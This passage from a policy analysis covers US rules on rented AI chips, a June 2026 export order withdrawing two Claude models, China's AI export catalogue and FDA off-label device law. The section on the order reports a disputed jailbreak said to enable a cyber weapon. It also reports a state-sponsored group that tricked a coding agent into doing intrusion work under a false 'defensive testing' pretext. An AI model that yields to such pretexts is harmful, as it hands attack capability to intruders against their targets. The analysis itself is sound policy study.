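Nvidia's partners usually sell H100s in servers of eight, so the threshold is about 95 servers. With B200s, it is 42 servers. This number of servers will keep falling as chips improve, unless BIS raises the threshold.

An installation of 759 H100s is small by the standards of leading AI companies. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their maximum speed, a typical rate for training, they would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second and take nearly 13 months to reach 10^25 operations, the amount of training at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A customer just below the limit could train a useful model, but would struggle to match the best ones.

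The limit is also lower than the one in BIS's earlier guidance. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look more closely at data centres able to run at least 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. Ninety-five H100 servers draw about one megawatt. The older figure refers to the whole building, while the new one refers to what certain customers get from it. Even so, many operators that could ignore the older limit will have to consider the new one.

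The rule measures how much computing power a customer has at one time, not how much it uses in total. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for two years stays below the threshold and gets 16,800 chip-months of computing, while one that rents 1,400 for a month exceeds it and gets 1,400 chip-months. If BIS is worried about what a customer can build, the first arrangement may deserve more attention. Avellar and Grunewald's proposed audits of cloud companies would instead count cumulative operations, using billing records and logs of which machines each customer had.

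The rule is less clear about which customers' computing power the operator should add together. BIS's explanation refers in one place to power supplied to "an entity" and in another to "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s in the same building, each is far below the threshold but together they are above it. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on both the threshold and the method of adding up.

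Operators must also count chips across "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data to work as one. Without this rule, a cloud company could avoid the licence by putting 500 H100s for a Chinese customer in each of two neighbouring buildings. As worded, the licence requirement also seems to affect everyone else in a data centre that passes the limit, because it applies to chips going into that data centre, not only to those the Chinese customer will use. Morrison Foerster suggest that companies with several sites consider keeping such customers at one site and cutting that site's links to the others.

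### A capability, a user and a use

The rule combines all three kinds of trigger. Suppose an operator in Johor has 1,000 H100s to rent out. If a Danish company rents them to train a language model, section 744.24 does not apply. If a Chinese company rents them for the same purpose, the operator needs a licence. If a Chinese online shop rents them to decide which shoes to show its visitors, the operator does not need a licence, because BIS has exempted "commercial recommender systems", which are programs that choose what products, posts or videos a person sees. BIS exempted them on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat to national security.

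The operator can determine the first part from its own inventory. For the second, it needs company records, which exist before the contract begins but may be incomplete or false. The exemption, however, depends on what the customer does with the chips afterwards.

### Shell customers and split contracts

BIS requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. These checks are easy enough when the customer is a well-known company, but much harder when it is a firm registered in Singapore six months ago, with a local director and investors who hold their shares through another company.

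A Chinese developer could also pay an independent firm to rent the chips. The rule covers "direct or indirect" access and computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company, so subletting does not avoid the licence requirement. But the operator may see only the firm that signed the contract. The operator can ask that firm to state who its users are, and BIS expects the operator to be suspicious if the firm will not. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) warns operators not to rely heavily on the answer, since a signed statement cannot outweigh other signs of a violation.

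A data centre has an advantage over a company that sells chips because it deals with its customer every day. It can see who pays the bills, where people log in from and who calls when a server breaks down. If a supposedly Singaporean start-up turns out to have all its engineers in Hangzhou, the operator can ask questions and, if necessary, switch off access. An exporter cannot do that once its servers have gone to the wrong country. However, an operator that earns most of its income from one tenant may be reluctant to investigate that tenant.

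Splitting the work between operators is probably a simpler way round the rule. A Chinese company could rent 600 H100s from each of five unrelated cloud companies and have 3,000, nearly four times the threshold. Each operator would supply about 9.5 million units, would not know about the others, and could truthfully say that it had stayed below the threshold.

Training one large model on the 3,000 chips would be slow and awkward with the chips spread over five distant sites, because they constantly exchange results during training. If the customer did connect them closely enough, the sites might arguably become "linked" data centres, perhaps without the operators knowing. Running a finished model is much easier to divide, because each site can answer its own share of the requests. BIS says it wants to restrict computing power for both training and running advanced models, and split contracts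 are a bigger weakness in the restriction on running them.

Avellar and Grunewald conclude that cloud companies would probably need to share information about their customers, much as banks share signs of fraud, to catch a customer who splits rentals among them. The rule could then apply to the customer's total rentals. But competing companies would have to reveal who their customers are and how much they buy, and the system would miss rentals from any company that didn't take part. It would also need to recognise when five tenants with different names were the same customer.

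### Checking the recommender exemption

An operator that wants to rely on the exemption could start by asking the customer for a written description of the work and comparing it with the customer's business. Avellar and Grunewald rate that kind of check as low in effectiveness even for chip sales, and it is weaker still here because some of the Chinese companies with the greatest need for recommender systems also develop advanced AI models. ByteDance recommends videos to hundreds of millions of people and also makes the Doubao chatbot. Alibaba runs online shops and develops the Qwen models. Either could describe its main business honestly and still use the rented chips for something else.

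The operator could monitor the machines' power use and network traffic without reading the data on them. Training a large language model tends to keep many chips busy at a steady, high level for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. A system that recommends products to shoppers is likely to be busier in the evening than at four in the morning. These differences could expose a crude lie about what the chips are being used for. But recommender systems need training too, and some of the newer ones use designs similar to those of language models. A careful customer might also run both kinds of work on the same chips. Suspicious patterns would therefore give the operator a reason to question the customer, but would not establish what the chips were being used for.

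The operator could instead restrict what the customer can do. For example, it might rent out servers without the fast connections that large training runs need. This would hinder training more than it would hinder running a finished model, but it might also make the service unsuitable for a genuine recommender system. Or the operator could run the recommendation software itself and let the customer send only product lists and shopping histories. The operator would then know the use because it had chosen it, but a large Chinese platform would be very unlikely to give the operator its most valuable software and data.

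The remaining option is to inspect the work. An independent auditor could examine the customer's code and a sample of its records, and tell the operator only whether the exemption applied. This would protect trade secrets better than inspection by the operator, but the auditor would see only the code the customer presented and would have to confirm that the customer kept running it afterwards. More intrusive monitoring raises privacy problems, which Ansari considers more serious when the monitor follows individual queries than when it checks one training run. Ansari's survey of 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the running of AI models found none adequate against a highly capable state that operates the model itself.

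An operator probably could not verify the exemption without some inspection of workloads. But it could probably collect enough evidence to show that it had acted in good faith, which may be all the knowledge standard requires. BIS could then punish careless operators, but the rule would do little about customers who lie convincingly.

### How much to ask of data centres

Supporters of the rule have a strong argument from consistency. Before November 2026, a company in Shenzhen could not import a restricted chip without a licence, but it could rent thousands of them in a nearby country. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension" of the old ones. ABC News reports that many lawmakers see renting processing power as one of several loopholes in the export rules, and that some also want the Commerce Department to track chips after export.

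Lawyers who advise the industry put more weight on what operators can realistically find out. Morgan Lewis wrote in February 2026, before the rule existed, that data centres "are not the police, nor are they even financial institutions". It expected them to make many subjective judgements about risk and to get some wrong. It also said that Chinese law may prevent Chinese customers from signing a contract acknowledging that US export controls apply to them.

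These firms' complaints are not surprising, since their clients would have to pay for the checks, but an operator does risk more by accepting a dishonest Chinese shop, which may lead to a large penalty or the loss of its chip supply, than by turning away an honest one and losing a customer. In July 2025 BIS and the Justice Department settled with an exporter for $140 million over sales that the exporter had "reason to know" were unlawful. Some operators will probably decide that the exemption for recommender systems is not worth the risk and refuse all Chinese customers above the threshold. The rule would then work as a ban based on the user, even though BIS wrote an exemption based on the use.

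Companies can send BIS comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements for chips. This threat gives governments such as Malaysia's a reason to make their own checks. Unlike BIS, Malaysia's government can send inspectors into a data centre in Johor without asking permission.

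## The June 2026 export order on two Claude models

Chip controls affect AI models only indirectly, by limiting the computing power available to train and run them. The US government has also tried twice to apply export law to the models themselves. The first attempt, in January 2025, used a compute threshold, but BIS never enforced it. The second, in June 2026, named two Anthropic models and led the company to withdraw them worldwide.

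### A compute threshold that BIS never enforced

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned chips, but as BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains, it also added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. BIS gave these weights their own entry on the control list, 4E091.

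According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the entry covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days would take about 32,500 H100s running at 40 percent of their maximum speed. Developers know roughly how much computation they have used, so they could have applied the threshold without predicting how the model would be used.

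The control applied to transfers of model weights, such as when a developer copies a model to a data centre abroad. 4E091 would not have affected someone in Paris using a chatbot, because they receive answers and no weights. BIS also tied customer checks to the same threshold by adding a red flag for cloud companies that help train a model covered by 4E091 for a customer headquartered in certain countries.

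Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind the rule, and the official in charge of BIS told enforcement staff to ignore it, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports. A press release cannot repeal a regulation, but many later accounts, including Woodward and Rogoyski's, treat the announcement as the end of the rule. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found the rule still in the Code of Federal Regulations. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS did not formally remove 4E091 until 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips.

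When officials became alarmed about Anthropic's models in June 2026, a capability-based control on model weights was still on the books. It would have been little use to them, because Anthropic was not releasing the weights to the public and officials were worried about what people could get the models to do through Anthropic's servers.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable, the public version, had cyberattack safeguards that Mythos lacked. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable before its release and had approved it (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

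At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes.

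The order left Americans in the United States free to use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to separate them from everyone else, so it disabled the models for all customers that evening. Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to cut off "all users in all regions", according to LBC (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski say that companies that had built the models into their daily work had to stop in the middle of tasks.

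More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). They asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement removed.

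A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It included no exemption for Fable 5, the version most people used. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that public access to Fable returned on 30 June. Woodward and Rogoyski say international access returned on 1 July, with tighter guardrails.

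### Is-informed letters

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, with which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells a company that it needs a licence for transactions that previously did not require one. The requirement applies at once, and BIS does not have to publish a draft or wait for comments first. BIS normally keeps the letter confidential.

These letters fill a gap in the knowledge standard. If BIS knows something about a customer that the exporter does not, it can inform the exporter, after which the exporter's own ignorance no longer matters.

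According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular parties in China. A chip company that receives one can search its order book for the names and stop those shipments. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic named no suspect customers. It covered nearly everyone outside the United States and millions of people inside it, so Anthropic could learn very little from it about which customers to worry about.

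One of the two legal grounds the letter cited was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The four members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process that they say the Act requires.

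The other was section 744.22 of the export regulations. It lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick cited this risk in the letter, according to the Miami Herald, but gave no evidence for it.

### Whether using a model exports it

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled item. The department had also never treated access to a running model as an export.

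The department's case starts with the claim that the models are "technology". The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. A blueprint for a missile engine qualifies because someone needs it to build the engine. Mayer Brown points out that the letter does not say which controlled items anyone needs Fable or Mythos to make.

The next step, that letting a foreigner use the model counts as a "release" of the technology, is harder to establish. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this stretches the term considerably, because users send text and get text back without ever seeing the model's weights, source code or design. BIS said in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and its opinions on cloud computing had long classed remote use of software as a service.

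The department could reply that users can extract the technology from the answers. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the replies. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this to Claude. But the Harvard Law Review essay offers a good answer based on how the regulations treat ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. A skilled person can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from the rule on releases to foreigners within the United States. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answer should not count as a release just because distillation is possible.

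*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests a narrower theory that avoids this problem, which is that particular outputs might be controlled technology. If a model writes out the information needed to develop a controlled cyberweapon, the user has certainly received it. This theory fits general-purpose models better than the others because it distinguishes a working exploit from a recipe. But it would justify banning only certain answers. To justify banning all foreign use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

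The order's worldwide reach was also new. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. A Chinese agent can open an account in Portugal, and the department might cite this to justify the order's reach. But Chinese agents can also buy chips through third countries, and BIS has dealt with that by naming transit countries and suspicious companies.

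Of these theories, control of the weights has the strongest legal basis and control of all access has the weakest. BIS seems to have been cautious afterwards, since it avoided claiming in its November rule on rented computing power that remote use is an export.

### The customer's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to cancel the directive and block its enforcement, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. It also argued that Fable and its outputs are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

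The second argument looks weaker. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that this protection belongs to the law on emergency sanctions, and that the department had relied on a different statute. The export regulations have their own exception for published information and software, but Anthropic has never published the weights of either model.

Legion regained access to Fable about a week after it sued. Federal courts generally dismiss a request to block a measure that is no longer in force, although a judge can let the case continue if the government could easily reimpose it. The lawsuit therefore became a poor way to find out whether using a model counts as exporting it. Congress could answer that question more directly by passing the Remote Access Security Act, but giving BIS the powers in the Act would not show whether it already had them in June.

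### A dispute about one request

The government gave its reasons mostly through David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled "the operability of a cyber weapon" and that the government had used export controls reluctantly, as a last resort.

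Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. The company said the technique was essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

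If Anthropic is right, the order arose from a request much like OpenAI's example, "find vulnerabilities in my code". The response could look like a cyberweapon to the government and routine maintenance to Anthropic.

Anthropic also objected to the standard. It said testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. It expected someone to find one eventually and said perfect resistance was probably impossible for any provider. On this view, a rule that withdraws a model whenever someone finds a narrow jailbreak would withdraw every advanced model.

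Neither side published enough to establish whether the flaw justified a shutdown. Anthropic had a strong incentive to call it minor, because it had hundreds of millions of users to lose and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amazon, if it was the source, is a large investor in Anthropic and would not obviously gain from exaggerating the danger. But many of the security specialists who objected to the order also had reason not to understate the danger, since they would be among the first to suffer from a serious cyberweapon. The tighter guardrails on the restored model suggest that Anthropic found something to improve, but they don't show that the original flaw was serious enough to warrant the order.

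The government's wider concern about foreign spies was reasonable. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the group had the model do an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, after convincing it that the work was defensive security testing. A more capable model with a weak safeguard could have made such a campaign more dangerous.

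### Why a nationality test did not fit

The order was prompted by a worry about what a model could do, but it restricted who could use it. It would not have stopped an American criminal from using the jailbreak, yet it barred a Canadian hospital from using Fable to schedule its nurses. Leaving access with US passport holders in the United States made little sense if the flaw gave users a cyberweapon, and there was little reason to cut off the hospital if the flaw was minor.

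The department based the order on nationality because export law applies to foreigners and was the quickest tool available. It probably did not think nationality was the source of the danger. Just Security similarly argues that unless the government is willing to regulate AI safety more broadly, it may have only one-off private orders like this one.

Anthropic could not apply the test because it did not know its users' citizenship or immigration status. A provider normally knows a customer's email address, payment details and IP address, none of which shows either. The IP address gives an approximate location, which a user can disguise. Under the export rules, a Canadian engineer in Seattle on a temporary work visa is a foreign person, while a permanent resident at the same company is not. Both may use the same company account, and Anthropic does not have the immigration papers that their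 employer holds.

If an American software firm had built Fable into a product with 50,000 users, Anthropic would have needed the firm's help to check their nationalities. The firm could in theory have asked each user for a passport and refused anyone the order excluded, but that would have taken weeks or months, and Anthropic had only one evening to comply.

Even a good check for foreign users would have left Anthropic at legal risk. If 100 million foreigners used a model and a new check stopped 99 percent of them, a million would still get through, and each could count as an unlicensed export. Companies can face civil penalties for breaking export law unintentionally, so a provider that received such an order would take a very large risk by keeping the model online for Americans. Anthropic could be sure of complying only by shutting the model down for everyone.

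A quick nationality check would mostly have removed honest foreigners, while the spies whom the government feared would have been the users most likely to pass it. The group behind the 2025 campaign lied to the model about its purpose and would presumably have lied about its nationality too.

Rozenshtein points out that the order's restrictions on foreign nationals also affected Anthropic's own researchers, including some who might have repaired the safeguard. The second letter corrected this after two weeks.

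Instead of asking Anthropic to judge each user's nationality, the department used that letter to approve particular organisations and let all their employees, including foreign ones, use Mythos. A provider can comply with that rule by checking accounts against the list. The list is also more closely related to the risk than nationality is, since Anthropic described the approved organisations as ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. But it helps only the organisations that officials have heard of. A small hospital may need to find flaws in its software as badly as a large power company does, but it is much less likely to have a contact in the Commerce Department.

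An order addressed to one company also raises a problem of fairness. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and it was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the order. Without published criteria, outsiders could not rule out that the order was a punishment, though these facts do not prove that it was. A threshold such as the one in 4E091 is crude, but it would have applied to Anthropic's competitors on the same terms. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could still publish a control based on technical parameters, using a temporary category on its list, so that developers would know in advance which models concern the government.

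France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* compares the case with earlier controls on night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption, and argues that overly strict controls lead buyers to look for other suppliers or develop their own technology. Losing foreign buyers would be justified if the order had kept a dangerous capability from a hostile army, but it is harder to justify over a flaw that the company and the government resolved in 18 days.

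### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed their own export controls in an announcement that also covers medicines and solar panels. The announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), would add 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. These AI technologies relate to large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing.

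For models, the main threshold is size. Exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters would need a licence, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Like 4E091, this is a capability-based rule that uses a technical proxy, but the two proxies can give opposite results. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of one), multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. Many of the largest models use only a small part of themselves for each token:

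| Model (invented example) | Total parameters | Used per token | Training tokens | Training operations | Over 10^26? | Over 2 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large but sparse | 2.5 trillion | 50 billion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | No | Yes |
| Smaller but dense | 400 billion | 400 billion | 50 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | No |

The Chinese parameter threshold is easier to check at export than one based on training computation, because anyone who has the weights can count the parameters, while outsiders usually have to estimate the computation. It is also easier to avoid, because a developer can build a smaller model and train it for longer.

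China's technology export rules differ most from the June order on remote access. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report a ministry spokesperson as saying that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A company would be exporting a restricted model if it installed the model on a customer's servers abroad, but not if it let foreigners use the model through an API, an app or a website. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the same distinction.

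This is close to the traditional American view that Lutnick's letter departed from. Exporters can apply the test, since a company knows whether it has sent its weights to someone. The test also makes sense because a provider is most able to act while the model stays on its own machines. But a foreign attacker who wants help with an intrusion needs the model's answers, and can get them through an API without the weights.

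The draft is lenient towards open-weight models. It exempts technology that is already public, and the spokesperson said that companies releasing AI technology as open source would get automatic licences, which would largely let them export as soon as they had filed. A Chinese developer might therefore face a full review to install a 2.5-trillion-parameter model for one bank in Malaysia, but would not face one to publish the same model for the whole world. These rules make more sense as a way to keep commercial secrets at home while encouraging other countries to adopt Chinese models than as a precaution against misuse.

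Some other entries in the draft depend on what a technology is for. The ministries would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities. Xie and Huang quote the spokesperson's concern that malicious groups could use the malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure. These entries are easy enough to apply to a specialised hacking tool. But a general-purpose model may be able to write malicious code and find vulnerabilities as well as do unrelated tasks, and a company exporting one would need to know whether that ability alone brings the model under either entry.

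The public could comment until 15 November 2026. A temporary duty to register exports began on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Companies must register before they sell a listed technology to a foreign buyer, license it for use abroad or let its owner come under foreign control, even if the deal is already under way. On the form, they give the recipient, the destination and the intended use. The ministries will therefore learn the intended use that exporters report, although the size threshold does not depend on it.

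## Medical devices used off-label

US medical-device law regulates devices mostly by their intended use, whereas China's threshold for AI models is based on size. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a device for the purpose its maker states, and the maker may market it only for that purpose. Doctors can then use it off-label, for other purposes, and the maker often doesn't learn which patients they treated or why.

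### How FDA decides what a device is for

Devices fall into three classes by risk. Makers of Class III devices, the riskiest, need premarket approval, which requires reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Most Class II devices can take an easier route, 510(k) clearance, where FDA checks that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale. In *United States v. Facteau* (2023), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, said the two devices must have the same intended use and either the same technology or the same level of safety and effectiveness.

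When FDA reviews a 510(k) application, it takes the device's intended use from the maker's proposed labelling. Once the device is on sale, FDA can also consider advertisements, what sales staff tell customers, the device's design and how the maker distributes it. *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), the current definition in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), refers to the "objective intent" of whoever is responsible for the labelling. "Objective" means that investigators consider words and conduct, including internal emails, but not unspoken hopes.

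FDA has good reason to look past a seller's own claims. Its explanation of the rule in the Federal Register (2021) mentions people who sold synthetic marijuana as incense, marked "not for human consumption", and others who sold balloons of laughing gas in the car park at a rock concert. The balloons had no label, but the buyers knew what they were for. If only advertising claims counted, such sellers could escape regulation by not advertising the real use.

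A maker that intends a device for a substantially different use needs a new clearance before selling it for that use. Without one, the device is legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", even if it has no manufacturing defects, and shipping it across state lines is a crime.

### Why knowing about off-label use is not enough

The regulation used to contain a sentence that worried manufacturers. The sentence, quoted in FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends*, required a maker who knew, or had notice, that buyers would use a device for some other purpose to provide adequate labelling for that purpose. But the maker could not lawfully market the device for that purpose without FDA's permission. Read literally, the sentence meant that a lawful sale could become an offence if a sales manager found out that surgeons were using the device off-label.

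FDA replaced the sentence in 2021, six years after first proposing a change. A firm no longer counts as intending an unapproved use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers are using its device that way. This protection covers only devices lawfully marketed for at least one use. The firm's knowledge can still help show intent when combined with other evidence, such as a sales campaign.

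The device rule is nearly the reverse of export control, where a seller that knows of a forbidden end use must stop. The rules differ mainly because a doctor's off-label use is lawful, while a sanctioned army's use of a chip is not. The device rule also gives makers less reason to avoid learning how their products are used, because reading complaints and talking to surgeons does not by itself create a new intended use. BIS, by contrast, has to forbid exporters from deliberately avoiding bad news.

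Congress has protected by statute practitioners' freedom to use a device lawfully sold for one purpose to treat their patients for any other illness. FDA explains in its *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025) that a patient may differ from the people in the trials, or may already have tried every approved treatment. If a doctor had to wait for a new clearance in such a case, they might have nothing to offer.

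This freedom once prevented FDA from banning one use of a device. In 2020 the agency banned devices that give electric shocks to stop people from injuring themselves or others, while leaving similar devices legal for other purposes. A Massachusetts school that used the banned devices sued, and in 2021 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the ban interfered with the practice of medicine. At the end of 2022 Congress amended the law to let FDA ban a device for particular uses.

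### Duties that do not depend on seeing the patient

FDA can address some off-label uses before they happen. The U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* lets the agency, when it clears a device through 510(k), require the label to include information about a use the maker has not proposed. Officials must find in writing that the use is reasonably likely and could cause harm, but they do not have to show that the maker wants it. This approach suits a product whose use the maker cannot see, because officials can predict a likely misuse from the design and from medical practice without following any patient. However, doctors may still use the device that way despite the warning.

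Makers must also report harm. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists adverse-event reporting among the general controls that apply to every class of device. A maker generally has 30 days to tell FDA after learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, whether or not the doctor followed the label. Hospitals must report deaths to FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker. Doctors' private offices have no such duty, so the maker may never hear about an injury there.

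Reports alone do not show how dangerous a use is, because the number of patients treated may be unknown. Ten injuries would be alarming among 100 patients but might be acceptable among 100,000. For some Class II and III devices, FDA can get better evidence by ordering the maker to run a follow-up study, usually for up to three years. This power covers devices whose failure would be likely to have serious health consequences, and many long-term implants.

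How well this works depends on whether the FDA notices problems and acts on them. In the law review article *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, Kim (2026) argues that the agency has a poor record on both but has nonetheless been shifting scrutiny from before devices are sold to afterward.

### Acclarent's sinus spacer

Acclarent, founded in 2004, made devices for ear, nose and throat surgeons. Its main products opened blocked sinuses with a small balloon, but that technique could not treat the ethmoid sinuses, which lie between the nose and the eyes. In January 2006 the company's officers, including the chief executive, William Facteau, approved a project to build a device that would deliver Kenalog-40, a steroid that reduces inflammation, to these sinuses for 14 days.

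The device was a balloon with tiny pores, attached to the end of a thin tube. A surgeon would place it in the sinus and fill it with Kenalog, which would seep out over about two weeks. The designers matched the pore size to the thickness of Kenalog. Saline is much thinner and would have run out almost at once.

Acclarent nevertheless asked FDA to clear the device, later sold as Stratus, as a spacer that would hold the sinus open after surgery and moisten it with saline. It named an existing spacer, the Rains Frontal Sinus Stent, as the equivalent product. FDA cleared Stratus in September 2006, a month after the application. The company planned to seek a second clearance later, for steroid delivery. This plan would have been lawful if the company had waited for that clearance before selling Stratus to deliver steroids.

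In April 2007 Acclarent asked FDA to let it change the instructions so that surgeons could inject saline or some "other therapeutic agent". FDA refused the following month and told the company it would need a new clearance before marketing the device that way. The company concluded that it needed clinical evidence, but its first study had to stop in December 2007, when FDA decided the study posed a significant risk to patients. FDA approved another study in August 2008, but that one stopped in July 2009 after reports of adverse events. Acclarent never completed an approved study and never applied for the new clearance.

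By then Acclarent was already selling Stratus. At a July 2008 conference that the company sponsored in full, two surgeons filled the balloon with Kenalog on a live video feed, and one of them showed saline pouring straight out of it. At a larger meeting that September, Acclarent divided its booth into a US side and an international side. Staff on the US side did not discuss off-label uses, but they sent visitors who asked about Stratus to the international side, where colleagues explained how to use it with Kenalog.

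Trainers taught new sales staff to ask surgeons "probing" questions so that the surgeons would bring up steroids themselves. FDA's policy was not to treat a maker's answers to unsolicited questions as evidence of a new intended use, and Facteau later maintained that the training was designed to keep staff within that policy. Surgeons who bought Stratus practised on model heads, usually with Kenalog or coffee creamer, which looks similar. The trainers told them that FDA had cleared the device only for use with saline, but the slides did not explain how to use it with saline.

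Most of the surgeons used Stratus to deliver Kenalog or another drug, and Acclarent told the FDA this in a March 2010 letter. A surgeon on the company's advisory board testified that he used Stratus with saline in about 15 percent of his procedures. Stratus brought in $33.5 million from 2008 to 2011.

### The trial and the appeal

A grand jury indicted Facteau and Patrick Fabian, the former head of sales, in April 2015. In July 2016 a jury convicted both men of ten misdemeanours for distributing an adulterated and misbranded device. It acquitted them of conspiracy and wire fraud, and found that they had not intended to defraud or mislead anyone. The judge in *United States v. Facteau*, in the District of Massachusetts, called the issues "challenging" and did not reject their request for an acquittal until September 2020. She fined Facteau $1 million and Fabian $500,000.

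The defendants argued on appeal that intended use should depend only on what a company tells potential customers. The First Circuit rejected this in December 2023. It held that jurors could consider the pores, the project documents, the internal messages and the sales training as well as the public claims. The judges added that "this was not a close case". The defendants also could not claim that they had no warning, since FDA had told Acclarent in a May 2007 letter that it needed a new clearance.

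Fabian also said that he played no part in the company's applications to FDA. The court replied that the crime was putting the device on the market, not filing the wrong papers. It added that an executive with the authority to prevent or correct such a violation can be guilty for failing to do so, even without direct evidence of involvement. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case have a harder task, because a criminal conviction under export law requires proof that the defendant acted wilfully.

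Critics object to convicting people on this basis. The Washington Legal Foundation's *United States v. Facteau* (2023) stresses that the jury acquitted on every charge that required a guilty state of mind. The foundation, which filed a brief supporting the defendants, also says the jury found that neither man had made false or misleading statements. This slightly overstates the verdict, since the jury found only that the government had not proved false or misleading labelling. But the verdict still means that an executive can get a criminal record for off-label marketing without intending to deceive anyone. The law firm Troutman, in *Did Congress Intend to Criminalize Off-Label Promotion?*, saw unease about such prosecutions in the trial judge's ruling. The objection is weaker here, where the company had a letter from FDA, than it would be if a manager had simply misread the rules.

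### What a company may say

The Constitution limits prosecutors when their evidence consists of a company's own words. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), the federal appeals court in New York reversed the conviction of Alfred Caronia, a sales representative who had promoted the narcolepsy drug Xyrem for conditions FDA had not approved it to treat. Device makers have since relied on the court's reasoning.

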